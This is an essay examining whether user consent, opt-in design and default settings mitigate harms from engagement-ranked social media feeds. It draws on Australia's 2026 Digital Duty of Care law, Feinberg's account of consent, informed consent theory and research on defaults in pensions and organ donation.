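# Does user consent mitigate harms from recommender systems? Opt-in, default settings and the limits of choice architecture

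## What choice are users being offered?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting how that person will respond to them. Large social media platforms use recommender systems to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts that appears when someone opens the app. Early feeds mostly showed posts from accounts the user had chosen to follow, newest first. Most large platforms now open to a ranked and personalised feed. Those that still offer the older kind put it on a second tab or in a settings menu.

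Critics blame recommender systems for harms ranging from wasted evenings to the spread of hostility towards women. One popular remedy leaves the software unchanged and lets users choose whether to have an algorithmic feed. Australia's Parliament passed a law along these lines in November 2026, and campaigners want Britain to follow. If the remedy works as its supporters hope, millions of adults will have made this choice. How much their consent matters morally depends first on what they were asked.

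### How a platform ranks a feed

An engagement-optimised feed orders posts mainly by predicted clicks, viewing time, replies and similar behaviour. Details differ between companies and change often, but the usual design has three steps.

The system begins by gathering candidates. Out of the millions of posts available it pulls perhaps a thousand: recent posts from accounts the user follows, posts that people with similar habits responded to, posts on subjects the user has lingered over before. A statistical model that has learned from past behaviour then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end and so on. Last comes the ranking. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

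score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one kind of response, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight the company gives that response.

The weights affect the ranking as much as the predictions do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 20. A cousin's holiday photo has a 40% chance of getting a like from this user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. An angry clip from a stranger has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25. The clip ranks first, although the user is eight times as likely to like the photo. If the company cut the weight on replies to 5, the photo would rank first, 0.45 to 0.35, with the same predictions about the user.

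A user who chooses "the algorithm" accepts the weights the company uses now and any later changes to them. Outsiders seldom know what those weights are. In Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), Isabella Orpen, who researches online harms at King's College London, described the systems as a "black box" and added that they draw on data users do not always knowingly provide.

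A following feed limits the first step to posts from accounts the user chose to follow. If the platform also drops the predictions and puts the newest posts first, the feed is chronological. But a platform can instead rank the posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement.

### Default, opt-in, opt-out, active choice

An app might have a settings screen with two buttons, Recommended and Following. The default is the feed a user gets by doing nothing. An opt-in design starts on Following and keeps recommendations off until the user turns them on, while an opt-out design starts on Recommended and keeps them on until the user turns them off. The buttons and the effort of pressing one are the same in both designs, but people who never visit the screen get recommendations only under opt-out.

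In a third design, active choice, the platform shows everyone the screen and asks them to choose, with neither button selected in advance. There is no default if users must press one of the buttons to reach the app. But if they can dismiss the screen with a cross in the corner or a "not now" link, the feed that then loads is the default for everyone who does so. These details, like the order and wording of the buttons, are part of what behavioural researchers call choice architecture, the way someone presents a set of options.

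### From "Fix Our Feeds" to "My Feed, My Way"

Teach Us Consent, an Australian organisation known for campaigning for consent education in schools, started "Fix Our Feeds" in 2025. In an open letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese that December, it called for recommendation algorithms to become opt-in. Channel 4 News reported that more than 15,000 Australians had pledged their support, including parliamentarians from outside the government and the main opposition. Under the proposal, unless users opted in, they would see posts from accounts they follow in chronological order, and any "discover" feed would show broadly popular posts without drawing on their past behaviour. Chanel Contos, the group's founder, said the aim was to let people choose whether to have a recommendation feed at all.

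The government replied on 8 September 2026 with its own plan, announced in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). Platforms would have to send new and existing users a notification offering "a choice over their default feed". Users could "opt in" to personalised recommendations or "opt out" and see the friends and creators they follow. Both terms describe responses to the notification, so neither establishes which feed users get if they don't respond. In the announcement, "default feed" means the feed that appears each time the app opens, whereas in research on choice a default is the setting that applies when someone has chosen nothing.

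The government's sense of the word still makes a useful distinction. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) pointed out that an app can have a good Following tab and still send the user back to recommendations on every visit. A choice of opening feed is supposed to last until the user changes it.

According to the Australian Government transcript, a journalist at the launch asked the communications minister, Anika Wells, whether the scheme was opt-in or opt-out. Wells replied that the platform would show a pop-up asking users which primary feed they wanted, and that they could revise their answer "over and over". When another journalist asked why the government had decided against opt-in, Wells called the design "optimal through the middle" and "a neutral choice".

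Observers then classified the same design differently. According to Rintoul in *Social media laws*, the draft fell short of the non-algorithmic default that safety advocates and the Greens, a left-wing party, had asked for. In Michael West Media's *Big questions remain over proposed digital duty of care* (2026), Caitlin McGrane, a social media expert at RMIT University, spoke of asking people to opt out with a pop-up and worried that the compromise would satisfy nobody. Channel 4 News reported that Teach Us Consent considers the scheme consistent with its own opt-in approach. In the terms used above, the scheme is an active choice, provided that the user has to answer.

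### What the law settles and what it leaves to the minister

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November 2026, after the government struck a deal with the Greens (Jacqueline So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026). Most of the legislation concerns a general duty on online services to keep users safe, and a small part concerns feed choice.

In September, the Australian Government published an exposure draft of its *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) for comment. Under section 26, the minister "may" require specified services to offer specified "user empowerment tools". The minister would do so by legislative instrument, a rule that is made under an Act and that the Senate can strike down. These tools let people manage how a service's design features operate for them, and the draft gives control over recommended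 content as an example. The section does not mention any particular platform, notifications, a following feed or default settings. A platform would breach its duty of care if it failed to provide a required tool, but no tool is required unless the minister makes such a rule.

The draft also doesn't clearly distinguish the two feeds. Under its definition, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material by reference to any information associated with a user's account and display that material to the user. A list of followed accounts is such information, so on a literal reading a plain following feed has a recommender feature too. Whoever writes the rules will have to specify how the two feeds differ. The draft requires the minister to seek advice from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, before making several sorts of rule, but it doesn't list the rules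 on user empowerment tools among them.

The bill changed on its way through Parliament. For example, the maximum penalty became the greater of A$109.2 million and 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. The September wording is therefore only a guide to the Act, and press accounts of the final version differ on how much Parliament itself decided. According to So, the legislation requires platforms to let users turn algorithms off. Smalley (2026) likewise reported in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that users will be able to opt out. GeekRadar, however, reported that the vote gave the minister powers and that the department was still consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work. That fits the structure of the draft better. The accounts can be reconciled, because the option becomes mandatory once the minister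 has made a rule requiring it.

There is less doubt about timing. Under the draft, the duty of care starts twelve months after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act, and Wells announced a twelve-month transition after the vote. The duty should therefore begin in late November 2027 at the earliest.

The September announcement provides for two answers but assigns no feed to a user who dismisses the notification without choosing. Section 26 of the draft doesn't assign one either, and Wells talked only about the offer when the journalist asked about opt-in and opt-out. The rules will have to specify a feed for these users. If they don't, an existing user who never answers would presumably keep their current feed, which on most large platforms is the recommended one. The neutral choice would then work as an opt-out for people who habitually dismiss pop-ups.

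A user who does answer decides somewhat less than the slogan suggests. GeekRadar noted that choosing the following feed determines which accounts supply the posts but not the order in which they appear, although Rintoul described that feed as chronological. Choosing it also does not stop the platform from collecting data. As a contributor to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* put it, "You cannot opt out of being profiled." The choice is between two whole feeds, a format that one expert in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) criticised as all-or-nothing.

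### A user who says yes

Wells told the launch that, for adults, the law is "just a question of illegality and choice". For people under 18, the law also protects against harmful content and harmful design features. If a feed harms an adult through lawful posts, the adult's main protection, on the minister's account, is choice.

The harms at issue fall into four kinds. The most ordinary is lost time, and the regret of someone who meant to look for five minutes and stayed for an hour. The second is distress. Jim Hungerford of the Butterfly Foundation, an Australian eating disorder charity, said at the launch that its helpline hears every day from people whose feeds are full of idealised, weight-focused content. Because these people sought help, their accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is or how much of it ranking causes. Third, a feed may change what people believe.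 Orpen told Channel 4 News that young men in particular start from fairly benign posts and receive more and more extreme ones. The fourth is harm to other people, who may never have opened the app. A British government-funded centre on violence against women judged it "highly likely" that algorithmic amplification had significantly influenced a three-year rise in online misogyny, though this is an assessment by analysts rather than a measured effect. The much-quoted poll finding that 73% of Gen Z social media users have seen misogynistic content online is even weaker evidence about ranking, because it doesn't show which kind of feed delivered the content.

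Suppose Kerry, a 41-year-old in Geelong, opens an app some time after the rules take effect and sees the notification. It describes both feeds in plain language, neither button is preselected, and she can take her time. She picks the recommended feed because she likes coming across furniture restorers and small local businesses she would never have thought to look for.

For months Kerry is glad of it. She finds a good upholsterer, but she also loses more evenings than she would like. After she watches one video about a rare cancer to the end, the feed shows her dozens more, and she starts to sleep badly. She comes to believe her city is far more dangerous than she used to think, though she can't say when she changed her mind. One night she shares a clip that falsely accuses a local councillor of corruption, and strangers send the councillor threats for a week. Kerry regrets all of this except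 finding the upholsterer. Nobody lied to her, and she could have switched feeds on any of those evenings.

The government expects many users to choose as Kerry did. "Lots of people are going to want to choose the algorithm," Wells said at the launch, and "we respect that choice". Respecting her choice at least means letting her have the feed. It might also mean treating the feed's effects on her as her own affair, a much larger claim that would suit the platform very well. The button she pressed named a feed but didn't mention the weight on replies, the cancer videos or the councillor, so it is unclear what she has agreed to.

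## When does saying yes excuse a harm?

Lawyers have an old maxim for cases like Kerry's, *volenti non fit injuria*, or roughly "a willing person suffers no wrong". If it applies to her, she has no complaint against the platform for giving her the feed she asked for, however badly her evenings went. The feed may still have harmed her, since a wrong in this maxim is different from a harm.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) distinguished two senses of "harm" in *Harm to Self*, part of his study of what the criminal law may forbid. One is a setback to a person's interests, such as a broken nose or a month of bad sleep. The other is a wrong, meaning a violation of the person's rights. The two usually occur together, but a stranger who lets himself into an empty house, sits in the armchair and leaves everything as he found it wrongs the owner without significantly setting back the owner's interests.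 A boxer whose opponent breaks his nose suffers a setback but is not wronged, because he agreed to the fight. If a stranger punches a pedestrian in the street and breaks his nose, the injury is the same, but the pedestrian has a grievance because he did not consent.

A feed user may likewise have no grievance and still be harmed. A government that wants fewer people to lose sleep can't count a sleepless user as a success just because she opted in.

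### What a yes can change

Saying yes to an act could stop it from being a wrong, reduce the harm it does, or move responsibility for the harm to the person who agreed. People confuse these effects partly because, in the standard examples, consent does the first two at once. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". In both examples, consent removes both the wrong and the harm, because the act was bad only in that somebody didn't want it.

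Surgery is different, since an incision heals at the same rate whether or not the patient signed the form. Some effects of a feed are like the handshake. A stream of posts from strangers is an intrusion for someone who wanted her friends' news, but a pleasure for someone who asked to see strangers' posts. Lost sleep is more like the incision, as are Kerry's lost evenings and her mistaken idea of how dangerous Geelong is.

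Asking for consent reduces harm indirectly, by letting people refuse when the bargain is bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives protection as the simplest reason for asking, because patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it far more than their doctors do. If Kerry's brother knows that he can't put his phone down and picks the following feed, the total harm falls because he refused, but his refusal does nothing for Kerry.

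Responsibility is a harder question, and Feinberg treats it more carefully than the maxim suggests. He distinguishes authorising someone to act from permitting them to. A client who gives a lawyer power of attorney authorises the lawyer to sign the client's cheques, and as between the two of them, the client bears full responsibility for the consequences, as if the client had signed. Two men who agree to a grudge fight permit each other to try to land punches, but neither acts in the other's name. Feinberg thinks that in cases like this, consent splits responsibility for the outcome rather than transferring all of it.

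Kerry's tap looks much more like permission, because the platform sets the weights for its own reasons and doesn't rank posts in her name or on her instructions. On Feinberg's account, she and the platform would then share responsibility for what the feed does to her. He adds that a person who profits from another's foolish but voluntary agreement may deserve blame from third parties, even though the foolish person has no complaint, since *volenti* covers only what the two parties can say to each other. *The Volenti Maxim* (2020) goes further and argues that some duties survive even valid consent, so a person who agreed can still be wronged.

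Consent also differs from a promise, which puts the speaker under an obligation. Consent instead releases the other party from one until the speaker withdraws it. Kerry was never obliged to spend her evenings on the platform, and she could withdraw her permission whenever she liked, but withdrawing it in June would not undo what the feed did with her permission in May.

### The conditions of a valid yes

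All of this assumes that the consent is valid. Philosophers have worked out the conditions for valid consent in most detail for medicine and medical research. In that context, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "informed consent" as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. The person also has to do something to express their consent.

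Capacity is the ability to understand a decision and make it. Kerry has capacity because she is an ordinary adult choosing between two feeds. But capacity can lapse temporarily. Feinberg imagines a man who agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and ill-informed. Other people may stop the plan that night, but they can no longer stop it on that ground if he agrees again the next morning, sober and informed. Kerry consented on the settings screen, with time to think. Her later decisions to watch one more clip at one in the morning are separate acts, made in a worse state, and a critic who thinks that a feed wears down self-control will want to examine those decisions.

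Information involves both what the other party discloses and what the person takes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for disclosure, under which Kerry would receive quite different notices. The professional standard requires doctors to tell patients what doctors customarily tell them. Applied to feeds, it would let the industry's own habits determine what is disclosed, and Kerry would learn next to nothing. The reasonable-person standard requires disclosing whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent. A reasonable user would presumably want to know that the ranking predicts what she will respond to, which may not be what she will be glad to have seen. Under the individual standard, disclosure depends on the particular person's concerns. If Kerry is prone to worry about illness, she would want to know that finishing one video about a disease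 can bring dozens more.

Nearly everyone agrees that lying about pertinent matters invalidates consent. Consent is generally still valid when neither party knows about them. According to the same entry, patients can give informed consent to a treatment whose side effects nobody has yet discovered. By analogy, a platform that doesn't know how its feed affects sleep has a stronger claim to its users' consent than one that knows and hasn't told them.

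Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when someone has been properly told the facts but hasn't understood them. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, bioethicists whose work in the 1970s and 1980s helped make autonomy the leading justification for informed consent, define it as autonomous authorisation, in which a person who substantially understands an act, and isn't controlled by others, intentionally authorises someone else to carry it out. They contrast this with consent in an institutional sense, which requires only that someone has followed the rules for obtaining it. A patient who signs without reading has consented in the institutional sense. The signature may show that the patient trusts the surgeon, but it isn't an informed decision about the operation. Kerry's tap on the government's notification could likewise satisfy the rule, and the platform could truthfully record that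 she chose, even if she had no idea what personalised ranking involves.

Other philosophers require less of the person who consents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gopal Sreenivasan, among others, the view that consent is valid if investigators have given people a real opportunity to understand, even if comprehension stays poor. On this view, if Kerry skimmed a clear notice, that was her choice and her consent still counts. This seems right as a rule about blame, since a platform can't make people read. It is less convincing as an account of what Kerry accepted, because she had no attitude towards a risk that never occurred to her.

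A two-button screen does best on voluntariness. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she agrees. Nobody threatened Kerry, and the other feed was one tap away in the same app. This improves on the usual terms of online services, which a user must accept whole or go without. Solove cites Helen Nissenbaum's point that going without can put a user at such a social and commercial disadvantage that the choice hardly looks free.

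Manipulation is subtler than coercion. Coercion takes options away, whereas manipulation influences how the person decides, for instance by labelling one button "Best for you" and the other "Limited". Kerry's screen had none of this. Solove also asks whether people lured by free and dazzling services into giving up their data are really consenting. Philosophers who have examined "undue inducement", in which an offer is so attractive that it clouds judgement, tend to think this happens less often than ethics committees fear. The prospect of finding a good upholsterer probably didn't cloud Kerry's judgement.

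The remaining question is whether the user performed an act of consent. Feinberg insists that consent is something a person does, in words or by some conventional sign, because the other party can't see into anyone's mind. Kerry did this by pressing a button, but a user who swipes the notification away does not. Feinberg allows an exception when someone shoves a stranger out of the path of a truck, because the rescuer has overwhelming reason to think the stranger would agree, has no time to ask, and is preventing a serious harm. The platform doesn't meet these conditions, so it has no consent from the user who swiped. It might argue that years of scrolling show what this user would have said, but it has plenty of time to ask, and showing recommendations averts no emergency.

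### What was the yes to?

Even valid consent has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a definition in which one person consents to another's doing something "under a certain description". Any act has many true descriptions, and a person can agree to it under one without agreeing to it under another. The same feed could be described as "posts we think you'll like" or as "posts ranked by how likely you are to reply, with weights we may change next week". Kerry agreed to something close to the first description.

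No notice could list every true description of what a user is agreeing to, and one that tried would be unreadable. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue that informed consent cannot be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. They treat consent as a waiver of particular obligations that leaves the others in force. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the surgeon's duty not to cut but keeps the right to a clean scalpel. A critic of Kerry's consent therefore has to show that the screen left out something that mattered, not just that it was incomplete. What mattered depends partly on whether she was agreeing to an activity, a known risk of the activity, or a particular outcome.

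A boxer agrees to an activity, a bout under known rules, and accepts a known risk of concussion. He does not agree to be concussed, and he tries to avoid it throughout the bout. A surgical patient accepts one harmful outcome, the wound, because the operation is impossible without it, but accepts infection only as a risk. It is harder to say whether a feed user has agreed to an activity, a risk or a harmful outcome.

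| | Boxer | Surgical patient | Feed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | One bout under published rules | One named operation | Personalised ranking with no end date |
| Risk that most adults know of | Concussion | Infection | Lost time, some upsetting posts |
| Harmful outcome accepted as such | None | The wound | None |
| Clearly outside the agreement | A weighted glove | A swab left inside | Hard to say, because the user has seen no rules |

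The last row is the biggest problem for the comparison. Boxing has rules and a referee, so everyone can tell that a weighted glove isn't part of the sport. A platform could quadruple the weight on replies, fill the feed with quarrels and still call it the personalised feed, and Kerry would have no document to check it against. The boxer and the patient also know when their agreement will end, whereas hers lasts until she thinks to cancel it. Her relationship with the platform is also unlike either of theirs. A boxer knows that his opponent means to hit him, and a patient can expect the surgeon to be trying to help. A feed is offered as a service, but the company ranks posts mainly to get responses that are useful to itself.

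American courts have long struggled with agreement to risk, which they call "assumption of risk". *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002) lists the main kinds: express, implied primary and implied secondary. In express assumption, the injured person agreed beforehand to give up a claim, often by signing a waiver. In implied primary assumption, the other side owed no duty about that danger or was not careless, as when an ordinary foul ball hits a spectator. In implied secondary assumption, the other side was careless, but the injured person knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. The *Restatement (Third)*, an influential summary of American law, proposed replacing the label with plainer ones such as "contractual waiver", "no duty" and "contributory negligence". In 1963 the New Jersey Supreme Court had complained that the term was "so apt to create mist" that the law would do better without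 it.

"She opted in" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that Kerry gave up her complaint, that the platform did nothing wrong, or that she was careless about how she spent her evenings. Each claim needs its own argument, and the fact that she pressed the button partly supports the first claim but not the other two. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) states the maxim as covering conduct to which a person "has fully consented", and Kerry's consent covers some of her losses much better than others.

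The excuse fits the lost evenings best. Most adults now know that feeds eat time, so if she accepted any risk, she accepted that one. The cancer videos are less clear. She could have guessed that the feed would show her more of whatever she watched, but perhaps not that it would treat watching out of fear the same as watching with pleasure. Her agreement is even harder to apply to her changed view of her city, because she couldn't see the change happening and so nothing prompted her to withdraw. And she couldn't accept the danger to the councillor on the councillor's behalf.

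### Consent as a fiction

Many legal scholars now doubt that online consent meets these conditions often enough to be relied on. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes how American law more broadly has come to rely more on consent while doubts about its moral force have grown. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy law scholars are abandoning the notice-and-consent model "in droves".

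Richards and Hartzog (2019), in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, distinguish unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent, which correspond roughly to failures of understanding, voluntariness and capacity. They don't want to abolish consent, and they think it is most valid online when companies ask for it infrequently, when the possible harms are vivid and easy to imagine, and when people have reason to take the decision seriously. Kerry's choice does well on the first condition, since she faces one such screen for each platform. It partly meets the second, because she can easily picture a wasted evening but not a slow change in her opinions. It does worst on the third, because any one evening on the feed does so little harm that she never has much reason to think about the setting, even though the harm adds up over a year.

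Solove goes further, arguing that most privacy consent is a fiction, whether the law infers it from silence, as American law often does, or requires it to be express, as European law does. He argues that silence shows only inertia, and that a click is better but still weak evidence that anyone understood what they agreed to. He cites a study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler in which making people click "I agree" next to the terms raised readership by only 1%. Simpler wording may not help either. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested privacy notices of varying simplicity and found essentially no effect on what people understood. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, reports that he still can't confidently decide whether to share information about his life on Facebook.

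He proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky" instead of treating consent as binary. Murky consent would give a company only a weak, restricted licence to use the data, subject to duties on the company and always open to challenge. *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019) is more critical, arguing that notice and consent harms consumers by burdening them with decisions they cannot meaningfully make.

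Only part of this argument carries over to feeds. Solove limits it to privacy, with good reason. People who hand over data usually never see what becomes of it, and they receive requests for consent from thousands of organisations. Kerry chose between two things she could look at, and the result appeared on her screen at once. The research on unread contracts is therefore weaker evidence about her case than about privacy, since nobody needs to read a contract to notice that a feed is full of strangers. The problem of open-ended permission does apply to feeds. Solove cites a review of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally, and likens agreeing to such terms to a blank cheque. Kerry's continuing permission, which covers the ranking however it changes, is much the same.

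In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer draw the opposite lesson from the same failures. They would keep consent but make companies prove it. Under their standard of "demonstrably informed consent", whoever designs the request must produce reliable evidence that the person actually consented, judged by what the person intended and understood. For a feed, this might mean asking a couple of questions before the choice takes effect, such as whether the ranking favours posts the user will enjoy or posts they will react to. Many people would find the questions irritating, and a fair number would probably answer incorrectly, but a regulator could at least use the wrong answers to judge how far users' taps counted as consent.

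### Choosing a ranking nobody can see

One such objection is directed at the Australian plan. In The AIMN's *Why an algorithm 'choice' is meaningless without transparency* (2026), Vasileios Stavropoulos, a clinical psychologist at RMIT University, argues that consent means understanding what one is agreeing to, and that "almost nobody can describe what these systems are actually selecting for". Stavropoulos was speaking of teenagers and of opting out, but the argument applies equally to an adult who turns recommendations on. For the choice to be genuine, Stavropoulos says, platforms should state plainly what the feed selects for and keep the user's setting in place, and independent researchers should be able to check what changes when someone switches it.

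Kerry needs to know what the ranking aims at, but she doesn't need to study its weights. Similarly, someone who takes advice on a pension needs to know if the adviser earns a commission on one of the funds, but doesn't need to follow the adviser's spreadsheet. If Kerry knows the ranking's aim, she can judge whose purposes the feed serves, and so how far to trust what it shows her.

Defenders of user choice can answer that people validly consent to many things they understand only roughly. Few people who have a general anaesthetic could explain how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a busy nurse drawing blood from a patient who knows very little about blood draws, and suggests that the nurse need not explain the tiny risks of a clean needle. If ignorance of the mechanism voided consent, ordinary medicine would stop. Kerry, who has used a feed for years,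 knows more about feeds than most patients know about their operations.

Common opinion is more permissive still. In experiments that Sommers published in the *Yale Law Journal*, with scenarios about sex, surgery, police searches and contracts, ordinary people tended to regard even agreement obtained by deception as consent. Some philosophers also hold that people can consent while aware of their own ignorance, so a patient who realises that the risks have not sunk in, but prefers to go ahead anyway, has given valid consent. Many feed users might likewise say that they know they haven't taken in the risks and prefer to use the feed anyway.

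This answer rebuts the claim that nobody can consent to a ranking they can't explain. Sommers's results add little to it, because they concern what people call consent, and someone can call an agreement consent while still blaming the party who lied to get it. The medical comparison is also limited. A rough understanding is enough to consent to an anaesthetic largely because regulators have tested the drug and the anaesthetist could lose their licence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that robust consent tends to matter more when an intervention is riskier and when the practitioner is more "conflicted and unsupervised". Kerry risks little in a single evening on a feed and can switch back, which argues for a relaxed standard. But the company earns more the longer she stays, and few outsiders can inspect its formula, which are reasons for a stricter one.

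Her years of experience help only with the effects she could notice. She knew that feeds waste time and show some rubbish, so her rough idea of the feed was good enough for those. But she couldn't compare her opinions with the ones she would have held on the other tab, and she couldn't know what the company had learned from watching millions of other people. Suppose the company had found in its own tests that users who finish one frightening health video get dozens more and sleep worse. Her idea of the feed as "more of what I like" doesn't cover that, and the company could have told her in a sentence.

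## How much does the default decide the choice?

Unlike Kerry, who pressed a button, many people have a recommended feed because it came with the app and they left it alone. Economists and psychologists have studied defaults in pensions, organ donation and many other areas, and have found that people often keep a default even when they would prefer something else. A platform can argue that users want the recommended feed because many of them stay on it, but that argument assumes that anyone who preferred another feed would have switched.

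### Pensions and organ donors

One of the clearest tests began in April 1998, when a large American health and insurance company started enrolling new hires in its 401(k) plan, a workplace pension account with tax advantages, unless they declined. Until then, employees had to sign up and pick a contribution rate and a mix of funds. The company now set the contribution at 3% of pay and put all the money in a money market fund, a cautious investment in short-term debt. Employees could change the rate or the funds at any time. The available funds and the employer's matching payments didn't change.

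Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired in the year before a company introduced automatic enrollment in its 401(k) plan with those hired in the year after. When each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months, 37% of the earlier group and 86% of the later group were in the plan. The company had abolished a one-year waiting period at the same time, which might have explained part of the gap. But participation was about 49% in each of two groups of employees who had faced different waiting rules and had to sign up for themselves.

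People's choices inside the plan suggest that the default did more than spare paperwork for those who already wanted a pension. Of the new hires, 61% were saving at the default rate of 3% in the default fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier hires had chosen. Madrian and Shea's figures imply that about 12% of new hires would have joined anyway at a different rate but stayed at 3%. Three-quarters of earlier participants had picked 6% or more, so the default probably led some people to save less, even as it drew others into saving.

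Lower-paid new hires were also much more likely to be on the exact default. Among those earning under $20,000 a year, 74% were on it, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. Because the company applied the default only to new hires, participation across the whole workforce rose more modestly, from 61% to 72%. A platform that changed the default only for new accounts would likewise leave existing users' settings unchanged.

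The other famous case is organ donation. In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people must register to become donors (opt-in) with countries where everyone counts as a donor unless they object (opt-out). Consent rates ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands among the four opt-in countries, and from 86% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria among the seven opt-out countries. The gap remained even though the Dutch authorities had sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, in a country of fewer than 16 million people.

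The comparison is easy to misread because the opt-out figures include people who did nothing. Austria's 99.98% means that two people in ten thousand had objected. Most of the others had not consented, on Feinberg's view that consent is something a person does.

It is also unclear how much opt-out laws increase transplants. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that actual donation was about 16% higher in opt-out countries, after adjusting for differences in religion, education and medical infrastructure. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed the evidence and also concluded that donation and transplantation are higher under presumed consent, though they called the default one factor among many.

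Studies that follow the same countries before and after a change in the law are less encouraging. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, examined Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, where donation was already rising. After allowing for that trend, they found that the switch to opt-out made no difference on average. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in. Donation after death rose by 7%, which could easily be chance, while donation by living people fell by 29%. Their later surveys and experiments suggest a reason: people who live under an opt-out law are more likely to think there are already enough organs.

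Registering someone as an organ donor doesn't guarantee a transplant, because relatives can often refuse, and hospitals need trained staff and a system for matching organs to patients. A feed setting affects what appears on the screen more directly, so a feed default should change what people see more reliably than a donor law changes the number of transplants. But seeing different posts may not help people sleep better. A government can't tell whether its feed rules reduce harm by counting the people on the following feed, just as it can't tell whether its donor law increases transplants by counting registered donors.

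### Why people stay where they are put

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out designs. On average, the opt-out design raised take-up by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for behavioural research. In the studies of yes-or-no decisions, the increase was about 27 percentage points. But results varied widely. Ten of the 58 showed no clear effect, and in two the opt-out design lowered take-up. Effects tended to be larger for purchases and smaller for environmental decisions.

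Researchers usually offer three explanations for default effects, and the most obvious is effort. Keeping the default takes none, but changing it means finding the setting and deciding what to choose, which is often more tiring. The employees in the pension study could choose any contribution rate from 1% to 15% and divide the money among nine funds, and Madrian and Shea think that many put the decision off. Switching feeds is much easier, unless the app goes back to recommendations on every visit.

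People may also take a default as advice. Many of the new hires seem to have assumed that the company had picked a sensible investment for them. A new user of a social media app might similarly assume that it opens on the feed most people like best. The guess is reasonable, but the company that runs the app earns more when users stay longer. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that defaults have less influence on people who distrust whoever set them, which may be why some users look for the other tab as soon as they install the app.

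The last explanation is that people come to treat the default as their own. They compare the alternatives with what they already have, and a loss usually feels larger than a gain of the same size. A woman who has had the recommended feed for years will think first of the posts from interesting strangers she would lose by switching. If she had started with a feed of only the accounts she follows, she might think first of her friends' posts getting lost among posts from strangers.

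Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to find out which explanation for why defaults work matters most by having two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of switching made no detectable difference, but the researchers advise caution about this result, partly because few of the studies varied effort much. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile, for instance, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then required a notarised statement.

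What we can infer from a user keeping the default feed depends on why she kept it. If she took the default as good advice, she had at least formed a view of the feed, though she may have been wrong to trust whoever set it. If she couldn't be bothered to switch, her choice shows only that the difference between the feeds didn't seem worth the effort. If she has grown attached to the feed she was given, she really does prefer it now, but she might have preferred the other one just as sincerely if it had been the default.

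How quickly people decide also seems to matter. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Someone who opens an app to see a friend's message will probably decide quickly about its settings.

### What survives the correction for publication bias

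Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that don't, so an average of published results may be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. When they added estimates for eight studies that seemed to be missing based on their test, the average effect rose from 0.68 to 0.80. But they warned that such tests can mislead when results vary as much as these did.

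Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general, including defaults, reminders, clearer labels and other ways of presenting a choice. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that estimates how many unfavourable results were never published, and the average fell to 0.04.

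Not every kind of nudge fell equally far:

| Kind of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | Evidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strongly against an average effect |
| Helping people follow through | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderately against |
| Changing how options are arranged | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |

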